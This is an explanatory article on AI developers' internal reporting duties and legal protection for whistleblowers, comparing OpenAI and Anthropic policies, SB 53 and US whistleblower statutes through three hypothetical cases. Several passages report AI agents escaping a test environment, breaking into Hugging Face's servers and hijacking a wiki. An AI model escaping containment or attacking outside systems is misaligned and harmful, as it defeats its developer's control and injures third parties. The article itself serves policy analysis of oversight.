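# Duties to report AI policy breaches internally and legal protection for outside whistleblowers

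## Internal reports, outside reports and why they can collide

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it at work. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), contracts, handbooks and policies oblige staff to tell the employer when they see a breach of its rules on AI. Statutes also forbid employers to punish staff for certain reports, mainly those made to public authorities. An employee can often satisfy both sets of rules, for example by telling the compliance team and then a regulator. Problems arise when the employer requires staff to report to it first or forbids them to tell anyone else, or when no statute covers the concern.

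### The basic terms

An AI policy breach is conduct that breaks a company's own rules on building, testing, releasing or using AI. Skipping a safety test that those rules require is a breach even if no law requires the test. An internal reporting duty is an obligation, under a contract, company policy or law, to tell the employer about a suspected breach.

The Raising Concerns Policy (2026) of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is an example of what employers ask of staff. OpenAI tells staff that it expects to hear about conduct that might violate company policy, and it counts intentional violations of its AI policies as "misconduct", alongside fraud and harassment. A separate category, the "AI safety concern", covers any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Investigators handle misconduct reports by collecting documents, interviewing people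 and trying to determine whether somebody broke a rule, and the person who reported normally gets an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right decision makers had enough information, and may take the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI states that this second process is not a formal investigation.

An internal report goes to a manager, the legal department or a company hotline. An outside report goes to a regulator, a law enforcement body or a legislature. OpenAI's examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. Public disclosure means giving the information to the press, a campaign group or the public. A private organisation that tests AI models for safety does not fit these categories well. It may know more about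 the subject than any regulator, but it is not an authority, so a report to it is not an outside report in the sense used here.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Protection depends on what the report is about and who receives it, so an honest, accurate and important report can still be unprotected. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, as saying that existing California law generally covers whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but does not cover those who go to private third parties or the press.

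Retaliation is any adverse treatment of an employee because of a report, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. OpenAI's definition includes subtle forms, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

### What insiders can see

Staff at a developer see the raw test results, the arguments over whether a model is ready, and the decision to release it, while regulators and the public mostly see what the company publishes. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes whistleblowers as probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. Some dangers may also arise before release, when only the company's staff are using a model.

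Events in 2026 partly support this. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) points out that OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki, and the company kept quiet about it until outside researchers found out. Koch wrote that the silence lasted weeks, while Nolan wrote that OpenAI had reportedly known for months. Koch and his co-authors work to help whistleblowers, so it is unsurprising that they conclude companies cannot police themselves. But both incidents came to light without a whistleblower, because both had victims outside the company who could notice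 something wrong. Inside knowledge matters most for omissions, such as a safety test that nobody ran, because they have no such victims.

Employers have reasons for wanting to hear concerns first. OpenAI argues that judging a safety concern properly takes a great deal of context, which colleagues have and outsiders lack. Transformer reports that executives also fear broad protection would let staff give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. There is also some evidence that internal reporting works. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more internal reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may both attract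 more reports and break fewer laws.

Most people seem to report internally first anyway. AIWI also cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards had first raised the matter within their organisations. The figure comes from finance and covers only people who went outside and won an award, but it fits Transformer's observation that sources usually turn to journalists last, after official channels have failed them. Many of the AI company insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their employer's reporting system, and some distrusted it, suspecting that using it would quietly harm them at work. AIWI gives no numbers, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are probably less contented than their colleagues.

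### The "Right to Warn" letter

The issue reached a wide public on June 4, 2024, when 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. At the time, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, and of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

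The signatories gave two reasons why existing law did not help them. First, broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to act on them. People leaving OpenAI had faced this kind of restriction, because their exit agreements tied their vested equity to a promise not to criticise the company. Whistleblowers reported that practice to the SEC. Second, ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who believes that a model could escape human control may have no statute to cite.

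They asked the companies, rather than lawmakers, for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to take away vested financial benefits because of such criticism;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
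- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last item, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public straight away. They therefore accepted the idea of an order of channels, but not one in which the company alone hears first and decides what happens next.

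The gap that the signatories described has since narrowed but not closed. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later published one too. California passed SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for advanced AI that protects some whistleblowers. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) found in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most US state laws protect only reports of legal violations. They also found that federal law generally protects private-sector workers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, which tend not to cover AI safety warnings.

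### Three cases

How much any of this helps depends on what the employee has found. Three hypothetical cases, each involving a test engineer at a large AI developer in California, show the range.

- Case A: The company has published a safety framework, a document on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The framework promises a particular dangerous-capability test, meaning a test of whether the model could help someone cause grave harm. The engineer learns that the company skipped the test. The company's public report states that it ran it.
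- Case B: The company has an internal rule on red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. Somebody broke the rule. Nobody broke a law or a public promise.
- Case C: Nobody broke any rule. The engineer nevertheless thinks that the model is seriously dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, makes similar distinctions. The questionnaire in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) has separate entries for violations of a public safety framework, discrepancies between public claims and internal practice, and credible safety concerns that may not violate any policy. Case A combines the first two, and Case C falls under the third.

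Case C also has a close real counterpart. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly on the social platform X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Those quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) do not accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule. Unlike Coxon, the engineer in Case C would like to keep the job.

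### Where the rules can conflict

The most basic mismatch between internal and outside reporting is in the subjects they cover. An employer can ask staff to report anything. OpenAI's policy covers all three cases: Case A as a failure to comply with the company's framework, Case B as misconduct if the violation was intentional, and Case C as a safety concern. Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and according to AIWI leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. Statutes usually cover reports of illegality, so people who sue have reason to describe their worries in those terms. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued in June 2026, alleging dismissal for internal safety complaints. In the complaint, as quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused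 of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim presents a worry about danger as a prediction of lawbreaking, arguing that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

Another source of conflict is whom an employee should tell first. A company may want staff to report internally first, or to warn it before they contact an authority. An employee may fear that an internal report will give managers time to alter the records, or will identify the employee as a likely whistleblower. OpenAI encourages internal reports but tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. Statutes differ on whether an employer may require internal reports or advance warning, and on whether an employee must report internally first to be protected.

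Confidentiality can also bring internal and outside reporting into conflict. To show that a company skipped a test, the engineer in Case A would probably need confidential test logs or internal messages. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes both violations of AI safety policy and unauthorised disclosure to third parties, so an engineer who gives documents to the wrong recipient may commit a breach that colleagues have to report. OpenAI bans taking documents out of its systems except where the law protects the act. The scope of the ban therefore depends on the statute.

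A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how secrecy can make retaliation hard to prove. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the IT department had failed to switch off after Wang asked it to. OpenAI answered that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC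 News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave no further details. Based on what was known in the first days, Nolan thought the three probably would not qualify for legal protection as whistleblowers.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Kim's case is also hard to judge. Kim alleges that a supervisor fired him just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leadership, but that timing only suggests retaliation and doesn't prove it. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger laws, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of objections to a product launch. The company cited sex discrimination against a male colleague, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one could prove retaliation on such facts, though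 an outsider would find it just as hard to rule out.

Employees who report only internally can still face retaliation, and many have ended up in court against their employer. AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure is not evidence that internal reports are more dangerous than outside ones, because most people report internally first.

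## Where the duty to report AI policy breaches internally comes from

Companies mostly create this duty themselves, in policies and codes of conduct that staff must follow. US law pushes companies to set up reporting systems but usually lets them decide how firmly to tell staff to use them. The wording varies a good deal, even between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Duty, expectation and encouragement

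In the strict sense, an employee has a duty to report if the employer requires staff to report a certain kind of conduct and can discipline anyone who knowingly doesn't. If a company merely encourages staff to speak up, an employee who stays silent has broken no rule. Many policies fall in between because the company "expects" reports without explaining what happens to people who don't make them.

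The difference between requiring and encouraging reports is smaller in practice than the wording suggests. Most private-sector employment in California is "at will", so a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. It could dismiss an engineer who knew about a skipped safety test and didn't report it, even if its policy only encouraged reports. A firmly worded duty adds a documented reason for discipline, which the company could use against someone who ignored a breach and might also try to use against someone who told a regulator but nobody at work.

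### How firmly OpenAI and Anthropic word it

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy uses inconsistent language about reporting misconduct. In the general part, OpenAI "asks" staff to raise possible misconduct, and a page later it "expects" them to tell the company about conduct that might violate its policies. Staff who are unsure whether something counts should "tell us anyway". OpenAI threatens to dismiss people who retaliate, but it sets no penalty for failing to report. Its staff are therefore strongly expected to report, but probably have no duty to do so in the strict sense. Since OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that violates company policy, a strict reader could argue that failing to report is itself misconduct, but that seems a stretch for a policy that also uses the word "ask".

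OpenAI asks, but does not require, staff to report AI safety concerns when discussion with colleagues isn't addressing the problem. It also invites staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is reasonable in a company where people routinely argue about risk, but it also gives the engineer in Case C, who thinks a model is dangerous although nobody broke a rule, a respectable reason to say nothing more.

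Managers have less discretion because OpenAI expects them to escalate issues promptly through the official channels. An engineer who mentions a skipped test to a manager over lunch may therefore have started the formal process without meaning to. Contractors and other outside workers should go to their own employer first if their concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

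The two categories overlap. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its safety framework (the Preparedness Framework) as a safety concern, and it lists violations of law in the development or testing of AI as misconduct. Case A, the skipped test that the company reported as done, could be both, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. How the engineer labels the breach could therefore determine whether OpenAI "expects" the report or "asks" for it, and which procedure follows. The classification of Case B, the broken red-teaming rule, depends on intent. A deliberate breach is misconduct, while a careless one looks more like the "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" on the list of safety concerns. Someone who discovers a breach will often not know whether it was deliberate.

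Anthropic comes closer to a strict duty. Its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lists reporting among employees' responsibilities, tells managers to escalate reports immediately and warns that violating the reporting policy can lead to discipline. The warning is probably aimed mainly at people who retaliate, but it is broad enough to cover an employee who knew of a breach and hid it. According to the update log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company released the current version internally in February 2026 and published it on March 24.

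This duty is firm but narrow. It applies in Case A if the RSP promised the test, and in Case B only if the red-teaming rule is part of the RSP. It does not apply in Case C. Anthropic also now has two safety documents. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes the RSP as a voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as the document that meets the requirements of SB 53. The hub describes the anonymous reporting channel as being for potential violations of RSP commitments, and does not mention the compliance framework there. Many skipped tests would presumably breach both documents, but an employee can't assume that a particular one does.

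A duty to report every breach also covers many small ones. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An engineer who noticed them might reasonably have hesitated to file a formal report against colleagues. The 2026 version of the reporting policy adds a way to inquire informally about possible violations, which should help in cases like these.

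### What happens after a report

At OpenAI, staff can report suspected misconduct to their manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, in addition to giving the update within 30 days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and, if the allegations are serious enough, may notify the board's audit committee. For complaints about retaliation, harassment or discrimination, OpenAI may check on the person who complained again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

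Safety concerns not settled through ordinary discussion go to Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and can involve an internal Safety Advisory Group, senior leadership or the board. The policy sets no deadline for this review and commits Compliance only to following up and telling the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

The choice of category matters a great deal in Case A because this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may close the review once it finds that the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the responsible executives knew that nobody had run the test and approved the release anyway, the review could end without finding whether the company broke its published promise. The engineer would do better to report the matter as misconduct and mention the law.

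Anthropic staff send reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December 2025 version, which let staff report anonymously through software from the compliance company NAVEX. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went to the company's president. The 2026 update gave staff more reporting channels.

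This arrangement puts reports in front of someone who understands them and has the power to act. But a report that the company has broken the RSP is nearly always, at least indirectly, a report about the work of the person responsible for the RSP. The alternative route is also close to management, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, names Daniela Amodei as both president and chairperson of the board. Earlier versions of the RSP required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends, which at least gave the other directors a chance to ask questions.

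AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. Figures on how many people use the system, stay anonymous and face retaliation would be more useful than the wording of any policy. Anthropic has informally shared some usage information as part of a review of its RSP with METR, but AIWI was still calling for it to publish such information regularly.

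### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their whistleblowing policies in 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered. The Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions. The answers are the companies' own descriptions of their policies, several of which were not public.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
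| Violations of law | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Breaches of the public safety framework | Covered | Not selected | Covered | Covered |
| Safety concerns that may break no policy | Covered | Not selected | Covered | Covered |
| Misleading claims about AI, or gaps between public claims and practice | Not selected | Not selected | Covered | Covered |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, no technical safeguards specified | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards |
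| Deadlines for handling reports | None | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |

xAI stands out. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, so an engineer there could not have relied on it in Case B or Case C. This may help to explain why Devin Kim's lawsuit framed a safety worry as a prediction of lawbreaking. xAI also named no board member or committee among the people who could receive a report.

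OpenAI's answers show how quickly such a survey goes out of date. It told the institute that it had no specific timelines, but its January 12, 2026 policy, issued less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect, sets deadlines of two business days and 30 days for misconduct. OpenAI also did not select the option for misleading communications, which would have mattered in Case A, where the company's public report is false. Under the 2026 policy, the false report would count as misconduct if it broke the law.

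All four companies chose the most favourable answer on independence, saying that their whistleblowing staff could open investigations, even into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and one would expect at least some variation among four such different companies.

The survey also focused on what staff may report and how the company protects them, so it gives little idea of what they must report. The Future of Life Institute's separate review of public documents is slightly more helpful. Under Alibaba's code of ethics, employees should report violations of the law, the code or related company policies to the compliance officer. Meta's code of conduct describes reporting channels and refers to a whistleblower policy that the institute could not find in public. The institute found no public policy from DeepSeek. In December 2025, AIWI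 counted four major developers that had published no policy or only fragments of one: Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

### The law behind corporate reporting duties

Much of the legal pressure for internal reporting channels dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential, anonymous route for employees. It does not require anyone to use these procedures, and a complaint about a skipped safety test would normally fall outside them.

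Section 406 of the Act deals with codes of ethics for senior financial officers. The SEC implemented it through Item 406 of Regulation S-K, part of its disclosure rules for public companies. A company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and top finance officers and, under the current text on eCFR, explain why if it has none. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires written standards reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote, among other things, "prompt internal reporting of violations of the code". Mondaq's *Disclosure of Codes of Ethics for Senior Officers* notes that this definition is broader than the Act required. The SEC added internal reporting to Congress's list of honest conduct, accurate disclosure and compliance with the rules.

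Item 406 alone hardly affects a test engineer, because it covers only a handful of senior officers and lets a company comply by explaining why it has no code. The stock exchanges extended the requirement to everyone else. Nasdaq's Rule 5610 requires a listed company to adopt and publish a code of conduct for all directors, officers and employees. The code must meet the SEC's definition, include a means of enforcement, and protect people who report questionable behaviour.

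Anthropic is now subject to that rule. It applied to list on Nasdaq, and Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that its shares have traded there since November 19, 2026. The founders' voting power makes it a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's requirements on independent directors but not from the requirement to have a code of conduct. Anthropic already had a code for internal use: the advert for its *Corporate Compliance Officer* lists the code and "speak-up matters" as part of the job. The listing makes the code more important, because the RSP reporting policy leaves most misconduct to other rules. If the code requires staff to follow company policies, as such codes usually do, then a breach of any internal AI rule also breaches the code, and the engineer in Case B can check the code's reporting provision. The SEC's definition does not specify how strict that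 provision must be. A company could tell staff that they "must" report or that they "should", because either would promote internal reporting.

Some financial regulators require companies to address internal reporting in their codes of ethics. Since 2004, the SEC has required investment advisers' codes to make staff report violations promptly to the chief compliance officer. The rule in PocketLaw's *§ 1239.10 Code of conduct and ethics* is slightly less strict, requiring Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks to have a code reasonably designed to assure prompt internal reporting by directors, officers and employees. US law has no equivalent rule for AI developers.

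Government contracts can also give a company reason to require internal reports, whether or not it is listed on a stock exchange. Clause 52.203-13 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, requires companies with larger contracts to adopt a written code of business ethics. They must also tell the government if they find credible evidence of certain crimes, such as fraud or bribery, or of false claims for payment in connection with the contract. Because they depend on staff for this evidence, they have a strong reason to insist on internal reports. The clause also requires an internal hotline and instructions that encourage staff to use it, but it exempts small businesses and sales of commercial products and services from that part. A developer that sells a government agency the same access to its models as it sells everyone else may be exempt. According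 to Anthropic's job application form, the company is a federal contractor or subcontractor, but this does not establish which clauses its contracts contain.

Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a company convicted of a federal crime can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme. The programme must include a well-publicised system through which staff can report possible crimes without fear of retaliation. Lawyers design corporate hotlines with these rules in mind. The guidelines have little bearing on Case B or Case C, since nobody in those cases has committed a crime.

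ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is voluntary but covers more of the concerns AI staff have. One of its controls calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system at any point in the system's life. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken law or rule, so even Case C would qualify. Anthropic is certified under the standard, but a certified company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The control also doesn't oblige staff to use the reporting process.

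### Ordinary employers

Most companies that use AI do not develop it. A typical breach at these companies is an employee pasting a client's contract into an unapproved chatbot, or letting a model screen job applicants when the rules require a person to do it. Employers seldom need a separate duty to report such breaches, because the reporting duty in their general code of conduct already covers breaches of company policy.

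The engineering company Siemens Energy, for example, expects all employees to follow its policies and to speak up when something seems wrong, according to a version of its code, *Our responsibilities*, hosted by the compliance company LRN. Managers "must" report suspected misconduct to Legal and Compliance. An ordinary employee who notices a colleague breaking a rule on AI is therefore expected to speak up, while a manager who hears about it is required to report it. OpenAI distinguishes similarly between staff and managers, though in gentler language. Alibaba's code, which says employees "should report" violations of company policies, is firmer towards ordinary staff than either.

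Codes of conduct that mention AI are still fairly new. LRN's *2025 Code of Conduct Report* (2025) found that the share of corporate codes covering AI had tripled from 5% to about 15%. LRN sells compliance training and has an interest in the trend, but even by its figures the large majority of codes do not mention AI. In those companies, the duty to report AI breaches depends entirely on general wording about policy and misconduct, and staff may not realise that it applies.

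### The internal channel that SB 53 requires

California has gone further than the federal government in specifying what an AI developer's internal channel must do. A provision of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), applies to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. They must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the test engineer would probably qualify and a colleague in sales would not.

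The channel must accept reports that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. Case A falls under the transparency rules. Case C qualifies only if the danger that worries the engineer is grave and specific enough, and Case B qualifies only if the broken red-teaming rule was also part of something the law covers.

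The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. To update someone anonymous, the company needs a two-way messaging system, such as OpenAI's Integrity Line. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report, though it does not require the directors to act on it.

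OpenAI's published procedure for safety concerns does not clearly meet these terms. OpenAI promises to notify the person who raised the concern at the end of the review, but does not promise monthly updates. It also describes the process as not being a formal investigation, whereas the statute requires updates on an investigation. OpenAI may well do more in practice for reports that fall under SB 53, or have a separate procedure for them.

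All these obligations fall on the company. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under the section, but the section does not require employees to report anything. If the engineer in Case A has a duty to tell the company, it comes from the company's own policy.

The law also lets a covered employee use the channel on a good-faith belief alone, but protection from retaliation under the same section requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a danger or violation of the kind the section covers. An engineer whose alarm is sincere but unreasonable could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no protection under that section if the company found out who sent the report.

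## Which outside disclosures about AI the law protects

Most of the main whistleblower laws protect outside reports that an employer broke the law, and some also protect warnings of serious danger. None protects an outside report merely because someone broke a company rule, even though employers can require staff to report any breach of an AI policy internally. Protection therefore depends largely on where the employee works and whether the policy breach also broke the law. California has made it more likely that a policy breach is illegal by requiring the largest AI developers to keep some of their own safety promises.

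### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The report can go to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee doesn't have to be right about the violation or report it inside the company first.

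The law protects outside reports of a good deal of misconduct with AI at ordinary employers. If a company uses a model to screen job applicants and the results look like unlawful discrimination, a recruiter can report this to a civil rights agency. If the company's only fault was using a chatbot that its own IT policy had not approved, the recruiter may have a duty to report that internally but has no protection for reporting it to an agency.

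SB 53's whistleblower section does not cover contractors. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, AI developers frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so some of the people most likely to discover a problem have no protection. A contractor who works full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but they would have to sue to find out.

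The section also requires a violation. A warning that a model is dangerous does not qualify if no law forbids the danger.

### What SB 53 adds for catastrophic risks

SB 53 partly fills that gap by adding Section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. The section protects "covered employees", the same group entitled to use the internal channel, when they warn an authority of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

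The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
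- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer in Case C might think the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. That risk fits the definition if the likely casualties are high enough. The risk that criminals will direct the model in huge cyberattacks probably doesn't fit, because people would be in charge. A model that drives vulnerable users to harm themselves would also fall outside the definition, however many users died, because the deaths would be separate incidents and not of a kind the definition covers.

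The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on their own, which is one of the listed kinds of harm. But an engineer who had correctly warned that the agents might break into another company's servers would probably not have been protected, because the law also requires reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

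The Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high and hard-to-calculate threshold will deter people from reporting. This seems right, since nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a capability that no one has yet misused. The reasonable-cause standard helps a little because the engineer needs only good grounds for the estimate, not proof.

It is also unclear how many staff are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and so count as covered employees. A narrow reading includes only the team working on catastrophic risk, while a broad one also includes anyone in information security, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be a critical safety incident.

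The statute protects warnings about catastrophic risk made to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their own reports of critical safety incidents there. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, so an engineer in Case C could make a protected report to an office with little power to act on it.

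The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat. Under the text on Counsel Stack, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can also award legal fees and order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues.

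### How a company promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53's transparency rules matter more to most staff than its provisions on danger. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, explains that these commitments are legally binding and that a breach can cost the developer up to $1 million. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

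Section 1102.5 already protects every employee who reports a violation of state law. Once SB 53 makes the framework binding, a breach of the framework violates state law. Section 1102.5 would therefore protect a salesperson who learned of the skipped test in Case A and reported it to the Attorney General, though SB 53 would not protect the same salesperson for warning of a catastrophic risk.

In Case A, the company skipped the test and falsely reported that it ran it, and each is a separate violation to report. If the promise to test appeared only in a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, skipping the test might not violate the statute. Falsely claiming to have run it still could, because the claim concerns how the developer manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the company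 might argue that whoever wrote the report believed it. That defence would not excuse skipping a test that the framework required.

Staff can report other violations in the same way, including a missing transparency report and a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

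The weakness of this mechanism is that the company writes the framework. Staff can identify a breach more easily if the framework promises a named test before every release than if it promises "appropriate evaluations", because people can disagree about what is appropriate. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it could remove the promise to run a test before it stops running the test. SB 53 thus gives companies some reason to promise less, although customers, investors and governments may push them to promise more.

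In Case B, the broken red-teaming rule appears only in internal documents. The breach may violate SB 53 if the company's published framework incorporates the rule or commits the company to red-teaming that it didn't do. Otherwise, the breach remains an internal company matter. The engineer should read the framework closely before reporting the breach outside the company.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

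A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. That list was probably too short even then, and it is now out of date. Anthropic had already published a framework that it described as meeting SB 53's requirements, which is better evidence of its status under the law than outside estimates of its computing power. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and should now easily pass the revenue test for large developers. Kodama and Chen list Google alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that Californian and EU rules govern.

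In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The law still covers Anthropic, because "most" implies that some models used more, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

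The threshold may matter for individual models, however. The statutory framework applies only to a developer's "frontier models", which are those above it. If the company in Case A skipped a test on a smaller model, it might not break SB 53 at all, unless its framework also promised the test for smaller models. The rules on catastrophic risk seem broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they refer to "foundation models", a category with no such threshold. An engineer at Anthropic might therefore be protected when warning about the danger of a smaller Claude model, but have no statutory breach to report if the company skipped a test on it.

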